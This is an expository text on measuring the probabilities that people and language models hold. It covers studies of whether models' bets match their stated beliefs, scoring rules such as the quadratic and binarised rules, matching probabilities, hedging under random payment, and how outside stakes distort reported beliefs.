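Decisions can contradict each other even when concordance is high, because each decision can have its own threshold. A model might screen a patient at a belief of 40% when told to act above 33.3%, yet refuse the equivalent bet because its threshold for bets is 50%. Its behaviour would be easy to predict from one hidden number, but its bets would imply a lower probability than the one it stated. In the weaker models, Smolin and Wilder found different thresholds for equivalent decisions, often with a higher threshold for bets. They note that risk aversion could explain this difference, though that assumes points described in a prompt matter to a model.

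Framing made little difference in the strongest models. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, ahead of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. They also predicted decisions in one framing from rules estimated on the other two framings, with the instructed thresholds built in. For the most capable models, these predictions remained highly accurate even when the decisions came from a new domain. This accuracy is stronger evidence than the concordance figures that stated probabilities and decisions share a numerical scale.

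Smolin and Wilder also repeated a version of Yamin and colleagues' first test, using the hidden belief instead of a single stated probability. For highly capable models, the leftover information about outcomes averaged less than 5% on their relative measure. Noise in single reports may therefore explain part of the earlier failures, though the models and settings also differ.

These tests do not check whether beliefs about related events fit a single probability measure. One patient's having kidney disease is logically unconnected to another's having it, so any probabilities for the two events are coherent. Yamin and colleagues did test the law of total probability in their clinical settings, averaging over another patient attribute. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well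 on this one.

### Why the studies disagree

The four experiments differ in their models, in how they read a belief and in what they count as agreement.

| Study | Models | Belief readout | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, up to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Token or written probability, without the market price | Bet on the side of the price that the belief favours |
| Barkan and colleagues | Several generations of Llama, GPT and Claude models | Written probability, in the same conversation as the decision | Decisions fit a utility function estimated for each model |
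| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Written probability, in a separate conversation | Actions add no information and move with the belief |
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | Hidden belief inferred from several answers | One belief predicts the other answers |

Newer models probably account for some of the better agreement. Smolin and Wilder used the same method throughout their study, and more capable models were more consistent on almost every measure. But capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller open models, and GPT-4o bet perfectly on the coin but then bet against its own forecasts.

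How belief is measured also matters, because an inferred belief averages out much of the noise in individual answers, whereas Pal and colleagues compared one stated probability with one bet. A model can even reach different beliefs in two conversations about the same question because it reasons differently in each, as Smolin and Wilder found when they sampled several lines of reasoning for the same case.

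Pal and colleagues also set a harder standard than Smolin and Wilder. On Metaculus the market price changes with the question. If a model and the crowd broadly agree about which events are likely, the right bet depends on the small difference between their probabilities, and a slight error can reverse it. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds stay the same while the risk varies widely from case to case, so many of the decisions are clear. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.50, acts as if it were 0.42 and faces a price of 0.454. It bets against the event, although its stated probability favours betting on it. But if its other probabilities are shifted in the same way, it still ranks all the cases correctly and gets a nearly perfect concordance score.

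The GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Random noise and learning from the crowd can reduce agreement to chance but not below it, so something systematic must have driven those bets, such as a habit of backing one kind of outcome or a misunderstanding of the odds on real events. To find the cause, a tester could show the market price when asking for the probability, and ask for the probability in the same reply as the bet. If the model then bet in line with the new number, the price or the separate conversation had changed its belief. If it still bet against the number it had just given, it was misapplying the decision rule.

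## Scoring rules and other incentives for truthful reports

When economists want to know someone's probability for an event, they usually pay the person to report it. The payment depends on both the report and the outcome, so a careless or insincere answer costs money. A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if an agent does best by reporting the probability it holds. But payment also makes the report a choice, and choices depend on attitudes to risk and ambiguity as well as on beliefs. The payment rule can therefore lead a coherent agent to give incoherent reports.

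### The quadratic rule and risk aversion

Under the quadratic rule, a system that reports a probability $q$ for a home win receives $1-(1-q)^2$ pounds if the home side wins and $1-q^2$ pounds if not. The rule is proper, so a system whose own probability is $p$ gets the highest expected payment by reporting $p$. Reporting any other $q$ lowers the expected payment by $(q-p)^2$, so a system whose probability is 0.8 loses one penny on average by reporting 0.7.

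Propriety guarantees a truthful report only if the system cares about nothing but its average payment. With a belief of 0.8, a truthful report pays £0.96 after a home win and £0.36 otherwise. A risk-averse system values an extra penny more in the second case, so it will lower its report to narrow the gap. If $u$ is its utility for money, its best report satisfies

$$p(1-q)\,u'\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)=(1-p)\,q\,u'\bigl(1-q^2\bigr).$$

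If a system's utility is the square root of its payment, it reports 0.737 when it believes the probability of a home win is 0.8. It then gets £0.93 after a home win and £0.46 otherwise. Compared with reporting 0.8, it gets 0.4p less on average but 10p more if the home team doesn't win.

Now suppose the match has three equally likely results, and the tester pays separately for a report on each. If a system has square-root utility and considers each payment separately, it reports 0.373 for each result, so its reports sum to 1.12 even though its beliefs fit a single probability measure exactly. The arbitrage profit against these reports is 0.04 per unit staked, about 19 times the average that Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B.

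A negation check would not reveal the problem. The quadratic rule treats an event and its negation alike, so the system that reports 0.737 for a home win reports 0.263 for no home win, and the two sum to one. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern, a pull towards one half, in language models, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether it comes from the system's judgements or its incentives.

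The size of the distortion depends on what else the system owns. If it starts with £100 and has square-root utility for its total wealth, it reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.7995. The lecture slides *07 Beliefs* therefore list small payments as one solution, although small payments also give people less reason to think carefully.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, keep the prize fixed and let the report affect only the chance of winning it. For a single event, the procedure has four steps:

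1. The system reports $q$.
2. The tester observes the outcome and calculates the squared error, which is $(1-q)^2$ if the event occurred and $q^2$ if it did not.
3. The tester draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The system wins £10 if its squared error is below that number, and nothing otherwise.

The system's overall chance of winning is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]+(1-p)\bigl[1-q^2\bigr]=1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2,$$

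which is highest at $q=p$. Only two payments are possible, so the curvature of the utility function can't matter. The system doesn't even have to maximise expected utility. An agent that values a prize by the square of its chance of winning would also report truthfully, because the highest chance has the highest square.

The binarised rule still assumes that the system has a single probability $p$, correctly uses it to combine the two chances of winning, and has no other stake in the event.

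An earlier version of the article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students saw how many of 100 balls were each of three colours. They then reported the chance of drawing a given colour, for money, once under each rule. The root-mean-square error was 10.3 percentage points under the binarised rule and 13.0 under the quadratic rule. When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by an average of 9.2 points under the binarised rule and 8.4 under the quadratic rule. More risk-averse students' reports followed the true probability less closely under the quadratic rule, but risk aversion made no detectable difference under the binarised rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that these results held when a separate group of people used each rule.

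### When people see the incentives

The binarised rule did better than the quadratic rule in these experiments, but people may still not report truthfully under it. The table gives the chances of winning for someone who believes an event has probability 0.8.

| Report | Chance if the event occurs | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
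| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Changing the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the expected score by only one percentage point. The change loses 5 points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one, which can look like a good exchange to anyone who doesn't weight the two cases by their probabilities.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether seeing these incentives makes people more truthful. In each of ten rounds, University of Pittsburgh students learned the chance that a red urn would be selected instead of a blue one, such as eight in ten. They then reported how likely the red urn was, with a chance to win $8. The correct answer was on the screen, so the researchers counted any other report as false. The researchers told every student that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning,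 but varied the other information between groups of about 60 students.

| Information about the incentives | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 0.5 | Of these, reports moved towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| The procedure in words, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
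| Only that accurate reports are best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

(The last column is a share of all reports on those probabilities, not of the false ones.)

Students who saw the chances of winning gave about twice as many false reports as those who didn't, and the false reports were off by 17 points on average. Another group didn't see the chances at first, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their report had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

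Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped, so some of the false reports arose because students failed to combine the two chances of winning. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 25% of the false reports to this failure, 38% to the task itself and 37% to other effects of the incentives, such as a wish for protection in case the less likely urn had been selected. One student said that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn was selected. When another group chose directly among the pairs of chances, without being asked for a belief, a large majority failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

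Students who knew nothing about the incentives may have done well partly because repeating a number from the screen is easy. But the same effect appeared, more weakly, when students had to work out a new probability from balls drawn from the urn. With full information about the incentives, 33% of their answers were more than 15 points from the correct one, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other conditions.

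Such misreporting can make coherent beliefs look incoherent. In a simple model of their data, Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29% of the way towards one half when the true probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. If the three outcomes of a match had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this pull would give reports of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.29, which sum to 1.12. The binarised rule removes the distortion in theory, but people who understand only part of it can misreport by as much as people with square-root utility do under the quadratic rule.

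Giving participants details of the incentives can hide real differences in belief. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament. When participants weren't given the details, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. When they were, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

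### Matching probabilities

A system's *matching probability* for an event is the known chance of winning a prize that it values as much as winning the same prize if the event happens. The tester can find it with a list of choices, where each row offers either £10 if the home side wins or £10 with a known chance, which rises from 0% in the first row to 100% in the last. If the system chooses the bet on the home side when the known chance is 75%, but the known chance when it is 80%, its matching probability is between the two. The tester draws one row at random and pays according to the system's choice in that row.

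In 2009 the economist Edi Karni described a mechanism for finding the exact probability a system assigns to an event. The system reports a probability $q$, and the tester draws a threshold $r$ at random between 0 and 1. If $r$ is at least $q$, the system gets £10 with probability $r$. If $r$ is below $q$, it gets £10 if the event occurs.

Suppose the system believes that a home win has probability 0.8. If it reports 0.9, the result differs from that of a truthful report only when $r$ is between 0.8 and 0.9. The system then keeps its bet on the home side when it could have had a known chance higher than 0.8. If it reports 0.7, the result differs only when $r$ is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the system then gets a known chance worse than its bet. A truthful report is therefore at least as good for every threshold. The system only has to prefer a higher chance of £10 to a lower one, and doesn't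 have to average over the possible thresholds. But the penalty for a small error is even smaller than under the binarised rule. If $r$ is uniformly distributed, a false report lowers the overall chance of winning by $(q-p)^2/2$, so an error of 10 percentage points lowers it by only half a percentage point.

The way a mechanism is presented also affects the beliefs people report. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares Karni's "declarative" version, in which participants state a number, with his "clock" version, in which the known chance rises until the participant switches to it or it reaches the threshold. When enough participants were naive, the clock gave more accurate beliefs, partly because participants were more likely to use the best strategy.

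An ambiguity-averse agent has no single probability to report, and the two methods give very different results for it. For example, the maxmin agent in Ellsberg's urn problem knows that red has probability 1/3 but considers any probability from 1/4 to 5/12 possible for black, and likewise for yellow. It judges each option by its worst case.

| Method | Red | Black | Yellow | Sum | Black plus "not black" |
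|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probability | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Binarised rule | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 1.167 | 1.000 |

A bet on black is worth 1/4 to this agent in the worst case, so it prefers any known chance of winning above 1/4 to the bet. Under the binarised rule, reports closer to one half make the chance of winning depend less on the colour drawn, so the agent reports 5/12, the value in its range closest to one half. The same agent appears to give the colours too little probability under the matching method and too much under the binarised rule, but only the matching probabilities fail the negation check.

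For a pure maxmin agent, matching probabilities give the whole range. The bottom is the matching probability of black, and the top is one minus the matching probability of "not black", here 0.417. For other ambiguity-averse agents, the gap between these two numbers depends on both how wide their range is and how cautious they are. The two matching probabilities could also sum to less than 1 because of noise or misunderstanding.

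Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, proposes a test that looks for the range more directly. The agent chooses between three options, with a number $q$ that the tester varies:

- a chance $q$ of the prize if the event occurs;
- a chance $1-q$ of the prize if it does not;
- a chance $q(1-q)$ of the prize in either case.

An agent with a single probability measure never strictly prefers the third option, because its value is a weighted average of the other two options' values. The maxmin agent can prefer it, as in a bet on black with $q=2/3$, where the agent's worst-case values for the three options are 0.167, 0.194 and 0.222. An agent with one measure might choose the third option only at the one value of $q$ where all three are equally good. If an agent chooses it at two values of $q$, no single measure can explain its choices.

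Schmidt tried a version of the test in a small experiment. Participants perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock exchange, and about another participant's choice in a game, as about the unknown colour in Ellsberg's urn.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) suggests that a tester can also keep the quadratic rule and correct the distortion later. The tester first pays the agent for reports on events with known probabilities and plots a curve of the reports against those probabilities. The tester then asks about the event of interest and uses the curve to find the probability that matches the agent's report. For the system with square-root utility, a report of 0.737 becomes 0.8 and each report of 0.373 becomes 1/3, so the three corrected probabilities again sum to one.

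If the agent maximises expected utility and the tester knows $u$, a formula in an appendix by Offerman and colleagues gives the same correction without the curve:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,\dfrac{u'\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)}{u'\bigl(1-q^2\bigr)}}.$$

With the measured curve, the tester doesn't need to know the utility function, and the method also covers agents who distort known probabilities. But it takes many extra questions, and Hossain and Okui object that someone's attitude to risk may differ between the calibration questions and the real ones. The method also fails where the curve is flat. If an agent reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.4 to 0.6, no correction can recover the original belief.

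The correction also does not remove the effects of ambiguity, because the tester measures the curve on events with known chances. Offerman and colleagues found in their experiment that correcting the reports reduced violations of additivity but did not eliminate them. Risk attitudes can explain the reduction, while the remaining violations may reflect ambiguity aversion, incoherent beliefs or errors in the measured curve.

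### Prizes for the best forecast

Forecasting contests often use a proper scoring rule but give the prize to whoever has the best score. This changes the incentive, because the forecasts with the best expected score do not always give the best chance of winning.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that the home side has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the one with the smaller squared error gets a prize. If both report 0.60, they tie, which is worth an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.61 instead, she has a 60% chance of the prize, because she gets it whenever the home side wins. The other then does better by reporting 0.62, and so on until both report 1. Neither then gains by lowering her report, because the lower report wins only if the home side doesn't, which has a 40% chance.

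Exaggeration can also improve an entrant's chance of winning a contest over several matches. Suppose the home side has a 0.6 chance of winning each of ten independent matches, and 99 rivals honestly report 0.6 every time. An honest entrant ties with all of them and has a 1% chance of the prize if the organisers draw lots. An entrant who reports 0.61 every time beats them all if the home side wins at least seven matches, which has a 38% chance. An entrant who reports 1 every time needs at least nine home wins, which still gives her a 4.6% chance, even though her expected total squared error is 4.0, compared with 2.4 for an honest entrant. With more matches, reporting 1 every time soon has almost no chance of winning, but a slight enough exaggeration still beats identical honest rivals almost half the time.

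Contests can make coherent forecasters fail an additivity check in the opposite direction from risk aversion. If two forecasters agree that three results are equally likely, and a separate contest is held on each, both will report 0 for every result, since each result is more likely not to happen. Each forecaster's reports then sum to 0 instead of 1. They still pass the negation check, because both forecasters would report 1 in contests on the negations.

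The organisers can avoid this and still give only one prize by drawing one forecaster at random and applying the binarised rule to her report alone. Her chance of winning then depends on her own accuracy, not on anyone else's, so she has no reason to exaggerate unless she cares about her place in a published ranking.

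## Hedging across bets when one bet is paid

A test of coherence usually needs several choices, so an agent can use one bet to offset the risk or ambiguity of another, which economists call *hedging*. Hedging can make an ambiguity-averse agent choose exactly as if it had a single probability measure. Whether this happens depends on which bets the tester pays and whether the agent considers its bets together.

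### Two bets that make a sure prize

An urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone will draw one ball. A tester offers two choices and pays out on both:

- £10 if the ball is red, or £10 with a known 49% chance;
- £10 if the ball is black, or £10 with a known 49% chance.

A maxmin agent might consider any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 possible. In the worst case, a bet on either colour then has a 40% chance of winning, so if the agent faced only one of these choices, it would take the known 49% chance. But a bet on red and a bet on black together pay exactly £10 whatever the colour, while two bets with known chances could both lose. The agent therefore bets on the urn both times. An agent that gives each colour a probability of 0.5 does the same, unless it likes risk, so the tester can't tell the two agents apart.

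Ordinary risk causes the same problem. An article from Ohio State University describes someone who hates risk but chooses a stock over a treasury bill every time, because many stocks held together can be fairly safe. The lecture slides *Healy Elicitation Overview* list other difficulties with paying for every decision. For example, people who win early in an experiment may bid less afterwards, and someone may choose a left shoe over an apple only because the next question offers a right shoe.

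The usual remedy is *random payment*, in which the agent makes all the choices but the tester pays only one, drawn at random. Leonard Savage described it in 1954 and, according to the slides, credited Maurice Allais with the idea. Random payment rules out the sure £10 because the agent can no longer collect on both bets, but an ambiguity-averse agent can still hedge.

### Letting a coin choose the bet

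Suppose the tester offers the same two choices and tosses a fair coin to decide which one to pay. If the agent bets on the urn both times, exactly one of its bets wins, and the coin picks that bet half the time. The agent's chance of £10 is therefore 50%, whatever the urn contains.

| Plan | Chance of £10 if the ball is red | Chance of £10 if the ball is black | Worst case for the maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
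| Urn both times | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Known chance both times | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Urn for red, known chance for black | 74.5% | 24.5% | 44.5% |
| Known chance for red, urn for black | 24.5% | 74.5% | 44.5% |

Under *isolation*, an agent makes each choice as if it were the only one. The maxmin agent then takes the known chance twice, which reveals its ambiguity aversion. Under *integration*, it treats all the choices as one decision, compares the four plans and bets on the urn twice. Its choices then fit a single measure that gives each colour probability 0.5.

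Paying one bet at random can hide ambiguity aversion, but when every bet has the same prize, it gives an agent with a single probability measure no reason to choose as if it were ambiguity averse. Such an agent's overall chance of winning is the average of its chances on the separate questions, so it does best overall by making the best choice on each question.

In 1961 Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against ambiguity aversion. An agent that may bet on either colour can toss a coin to pick one, which gives it a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. He argued that it should therefore never accept a bet with a known 49% chance instead. But once the toss has come up red, the agent holds an ordinary bet on red, with all its ambiguity. Raiffa's argument works only if the agent still treats the toss as a hedge after seeing the result.

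### Coin first or ball first

Theories of ambiguity aversion differ over whether it matters when the coin lands. Let $p$ be the probability of red, and suppose the agent has bet on the urn both times. If someone draws the ball first, an agent that works backwards from the last event sees an even chance after either colour. It averages over the coin before looking for the worst case:

$$\min_{0.4\le p\le0.6}\left[\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)\right]=0.5.$$

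If the coin lands first, the same agent sees a bet on red after one result and a bet on black after the other. It finds the worst case for each bet and then averages:

$$\tfrac12\min_{0.4\le p\le0.6}p+\tfrac12\min_{0.4\le p\le0.6}(1-p)=0.4.$$

The known 49% is better than 0.4, so this agent reveals its ambiguity aversion when the coin comes first, but it hedges when the coin comes last. An agent that regards the two orders as equivalent, a property called *reversal of order*, would value the two urn bets at 0.5 in both cases, so its choices would not reveal its ambiguity aversion in either.

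In later theories by Saito (2015) and by Ke and Zhang (2020), whether the coin toss protects the agent depends on when someone fills the urn. If they fill it before the toss, its contents are the same whichever way the coin lands and can't be bad for both red and black. If they fill it after the toss, a pessimistic agent can imagine mostly black balls when its bet is on red and mostly red balls when its bet is on black, so the coin offers no protection.

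### When random payment is incentive compatible

In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) identify the condition that random payment needs, which they call *statewise monotonicity*. Suppose that, whichever question the tester draws, an agent likes what one plan gives it at least as much as what another plan gives it. Statewise monotonicity requires the agent to like the first plan as a whole at least as much as the second.

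An agent that meets this condition can choose its favourite option in each question, because no other plan gives it anything better after any draw. Azrieli and colleagues also prove that if a tester assumes only statewise monotonicity about the agent's preferences, random payment is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme. Paying for every choice needs a different assumption, "no complementarities at the top", which means roughly that the agent's favourite options from the separate questions are also its favourite combination. The shoes and the two bets on the urn both violate this assumption.

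Agents that maximise expected utility satisfy statewise monotonicity, because the value of a plan is then an average of the values of its parts. An ambiguity-averse agent that integrates its choices may not, and it can't satisfy both statewise monotonicity and reversal of order without sometimes choosing a lower chance of the prize. It prefers the known 49% chance to either bet on the urn, so under statewise monotonicity it prefers the plan of two known chances to the plan of two urn bets when the coin comes first. Reversal of order then requires the same preference when the coin comes last. The agent would therefore choose a 49% chance over a plan that wins with a 50% chance whatever the colour.

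### How many people hedge

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested how much ambiguity aversion random payment hides. They showed 434 people two bags of two poker chips each. The known bag held one red chip and one blue, while the unknown bag could hold any combination of the two colours. People could bet on drawing a given colour from the known bag to win €10, or from the unknown bag to win €10.20. Someone who chooses the known bag despite its smaller prize must strictly prefer it.

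One group picked a colour to bet on and then made a single choice. The other groups chose a bag for each colour, knowing that they would be paid for one randomly selected question. A die selected that question before the choices began in some of these groups, and after someone had drawn the chips in the others.

| Choices | When the die selects the paid question | People | Share choosing the known bag |
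|---|---|---|---|
| One | No random selection | 84 | 50% |
| Two | Before the choices | 87 | 28.7% (both colours) |
| Two | After the chips are drawn | 87 | 25.3% (both colours) |

Two further groups answered six questions, including the original two, and gave similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people integrated their choices and so hid their aversion, while the other half isolated them. In the six-question groups, most of those who did not show strict ambiguity aversion appeared neutral or only weakly averse, and few appeared to prefer ambiguity. One would expect this pattern if they were hedging.

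The timing of the random selection made no detectable difference. This surprised Baillon and colleagues, who had expected people to reveal more ambiguity aversion when the die was rolled first. The people who integrated the bets seem to have satisfied reversal of order.

Random answers could account for part of the drop. Someone who chooses at random has a 50% chance of choosing the known bag once but only a 25% chance of choosing it for both colours. Not everyone can have chosen at random, because the four possible pairs of choices would then have been equally common, and most often people chose the unknown bag for both colours. But if, say, 40% of people had chosen at random, they alone would have caused a drop of ten percentage points, out of the 21 to 25 observed. Baillon and colleagues also concede that some people may have followed a simple rule of thumb instead of deliberately hedging.

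The hedging effect was weaker in a follow-up study with 215 people, in which the researchers varied when they filled the unknown bag. When they filled it after selecting the paid question, the share of people showing ambiguity aversion was 11 percentage points lower than in the groups with one choice. This suggests that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse people hedged, but the pandemic cut the study short and the difference was not significant at the 5% level. People did not seem to use the mental coin toss that Raiffa had proposed. Filling the bag after people chose should have made a mental coin useless, but it didn't detectably change the choices of those who made only one.

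### Sealing the paid question in an envelope

*Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) recommends selecting the paid question before the experiment starts. Each participant receives a sealed envelope that fully describes one choice, and holds it throughout. The experimenter asks for instructions about what to choose from the envelope, not for answers to hypothetical questions. At the end, the experimenter opens the envelope and follows the instructions.

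In one experiment by Johnson and colleagues, 30 students each received a university mug and an envelope containing an offer of between €0 and €10 for the mug. The students wrote down the lowest sum they would accept, which averaged €4.99 for a mug that sold for €5.95. Johnson and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary random payment and report that theirs gave better results.

The envelope is meant to encourage isolation, since only one choice is real and the person is already holding it. But it seems to do little to prevent hedging. Baillon and colleagues used envelopes in the groups for which the die came first, and those groups showed hardly more ambiguity aversion than the others.

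Early selection has a clearer advantage when each question depends on earlier answers. Suppose a tester raises the premium on the unknown urn until a system agrees to bet on it. A system that notices this can keep refusing to get a better offer. If the tester has already fixed the paid question, refusing can't improve its terms, so the system has no reason to hold out.

### Hedging inside a single choice

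Some tests let the agent hedge within one choice and treat hedging as evidence against a single measure. In the full version of Schmidt's method, the agent divides lottery tickets between an event and its negation, at odds the tester sets. As in his simpler test with three options, an agent with a single measure has no reason to hedge. A maxmin agent hedges over a range of odds, splitting its tickets so that it ends up with the same number whether or not the event occurs.

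Schmidt repeats the task at different odds and pays only one repetition, to prevent hedging between them. An agent that evaluates its choices across all the repetitions together can still hedge. Suppose there are two tasks, each equally likely to be paid. Each ticket counts 0.55 on red and 0.45 on black in the first task, and the reverse in the second. The agent can guarantee a 24.75% chance of the prize by splitting its tickets in each task, but it gets 27.5% whatever the colour if it puts everything on red in the first task and everything on black in the second. It therefore never splits its tickets, and its choices fit a measure that gives each colour 0.5.

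The choices that Dembo and colleagues studied also make a hedge visible in a single purchase, because a person who buys equal amounts of the two claims with unknown probabilities has no exposure to ambiguity. But the experiment paid for only one of each person's rounds, so here too people could have hedged between rounds.

A tester can avoid the problem by asking only one question, such as whether the agent prefers a known 49% chance of winning or a bet on the unknown urn with a colour it picks itself. One answer can reveal ambiguity aversion, so the tester doesn't need to offer a second bet that the agent could use as a hedge. The agent can then hedge only by Raiffa's method of choosing the colour at random.

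### Stakes outside the test

An agent may also care about an event for reasons unrelated to the test. Suppose it gives the event a probability of one half and will have £200 if the event occurs and £100 if it does not. If the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, an extra pound is worth half as much to it at £200 as at £100.

Consider a small ticket on the event that costs $q$ pounds and pays £1. The agent gains $1-q$ if the event occurs and loses $q$ otherwise. Write $p$ for its probability, $w_1$ and $w_0$ for its wealth in the two cases, and $u'$ for the utility of one more pound. The price is fair when

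$$p(1-q)\,u'(w_1)=(1-p)\,q\,u'(w_0).$$

With logarithmic utility, $u'(w)=1/w$. The equation becomes $(1-q)/200=q/100$, so $q$ is one third. The agent would refuse to pay £0.40 for a ticket it gives an even chance of winning, because the ticket pays out only when the agent is already wealthier and extra money adds less utility.

Such prices can be perfectly coherent. With more than two states, the price of a ticket on state $s$ is

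$$Q(s)=\frac{P(s)\,u'(w_s)}{\sum_t P(t)\,u'(w_t)}.$$

These prices are never negative and sum to one. The price of a ticket on several states is the sum of their separate prices, so $Q$ is a probability measure and no Dutch book exists against it. But it is not the agent's belief $P$, unless an extra pound is worth the same in every state. Take a system that owns something worth more after a home win:

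| Result | Belief | Wealth | Belief ÷ wealth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.5 | £200 | 0.0025 | 0.333 |
| Draw | 0.3 | £100 | 0.0030 | 0.400 |
| Away win | 0.2 | £100 | 0.0020 | 0.267 |

The system would choose a small bet on a draw over the same bet on a home win, although it considers a home win more likely. Its prices would pass every consistency check. If it also stated its beliefs truthfully, a tester who didn't know about its holdings might wrongly conclude that its statements and bets came from conflicting beliefs.

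*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) analyses such outside stakes for elicitation by lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Small payments limit the distortion from risk aversion, but they don't remove the distortion from outside stakes, because the agent's wealth already differs between states before any payment.

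Paying in chances of a prize doesn't prevent hedging either. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility will have £200 if an event happens and £100 if it doesn't, and the prize is £10. Winning the prize raises the agent's utility by about 0.049 if the event happens and 0.095 if it doesn't. If the agent believes the event has a probability of 0.5, it reports 0.049/(0.049 + 0.095), or about 0.34, under the binarised rule. Its matching probability is the same. To recover the belief, a tester must know both the agent's utility function and what it stands to gain or lose from the event, or must choose events that don't affect its wealth.

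The outside stake can also come from the experiment itself. Suppose a system holds a bet that pays £10 if the home side wins, and the tester offers up to £10 under the quadratic rule for its report on the same match. The system believes a home win has probability 0.6 and has square-root utility for its total payment. Without the bet, it would report 0.575 because of risk aversion alone. With the bet, it reports 0.496, to earn more from the report if the bet loses. If the tester instead picks either the bet or the report at random and pays only that one, the system reports 0.575 again.

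Experiments on games often let people hedge, because participants are paid both for how they play and for predicting the other player's moves. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010), by Mariana Blanco and colleagues, examines whether this is a problem. Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich (2013) study hedging alongside the effects of stakes and incentives under proper scoring rules.

### What an AI system can see of its other bets

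Separating the questions helps even though people remember their earlier answers. *Separated Decisions* reports that random payment becomes incentive compatible again when the rows of a choice list appear in random order on separate screens. More people also switch back and forth between the options in this format, which makes their answers look less consistent. Because the format is incentive compatible, the researchers attribute these inconsistencies to people's actual preferences.

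A tester can completely separate the questions put to a language model. Yamin and colleagues asked for beliefs and actions in separate conversations because, in studies of people, asking for a belief can change what a person does next. A model that sees one bet in a fresh conversation can hardly consider it together with other bets unless the prompt mentions one. It can do so if all the bets are in one prompt, or if it has a memory, a list of its holdings or an account balance, as an agent that trades for a user over several weeks would.

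Raiffa's hedge is possible even in fresh conversations, because most models choose their words partly at random. If a model that may name its own colour says "red" in half of its conversations and "black" in the other half, its bets win half the time whatever the urn contains. A tester can remove this hedge by making the model's output deterministic, or by asking for the colour first and offering the known 49% chance afterwards.

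Separate conversations can also make hedging harder to identify. If a model estimates in each one that the urn holds few balls of the colour the prompt names, it will refuse both bets, although each answer on its own fits a probability measure. If it then accepts both bets when they appear in one prompt, the change could reflect hedging, but it could also occur because the single prompt shows that the two colours are in the same position.

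### Crossing the view with the payment

To separate hedging from a change of belief, testers have to vary what they show the model independently of what they pay. The experiments on language models described so far did not do this. For instance, Tak and colleagues asked only about red, so their models had no bet on black to use as a hedge.

One possible design has the model choose between the urn and a known 49% chance twice, once for each colour. The two questions appear in separate conversations, together in one prompt, or one after the other to an agent with a memory. The design combines each format with four payment rules. The table gives the expected choices when the model can see both questions and applies the payment rule as described. "Urn" means it bets on the urn for both colours, and "known" means it takes the 49% chance both times.

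| Payment rule | One measure, each colour 0.5 | Ambiguity-averse, isolates | Integrates, ignores the order | Integrates, works backwards from the last event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one question pays, and the prompt names it | Urn | Known | Known | Known |
| A coin selects the question before the choices | Urn | Known | Urn | Known |
| A coin selects the question after the draw | Urn | Known | Urn | Urn |
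| Both questions pay | Urn | Known | Urn | Urn |

(In the top row, the choice is the one on the paying question, and the tester varies which colour that is. In the bottom row, the model is assumed not to like risk.)

In the top row, the model sees both bets but cannot use one to hedge the other. If a model takes the known chance in separate conversations but bets on the urn in this row, its answers changed because it saw both colours, not because it was hedging. If it takes the known chance here and switches to the urn only when a coin selects the question or both questions pay, hedging is the better explanation. Baillon and colleagues took the same precaution by showing both questions even to people who answered only one.

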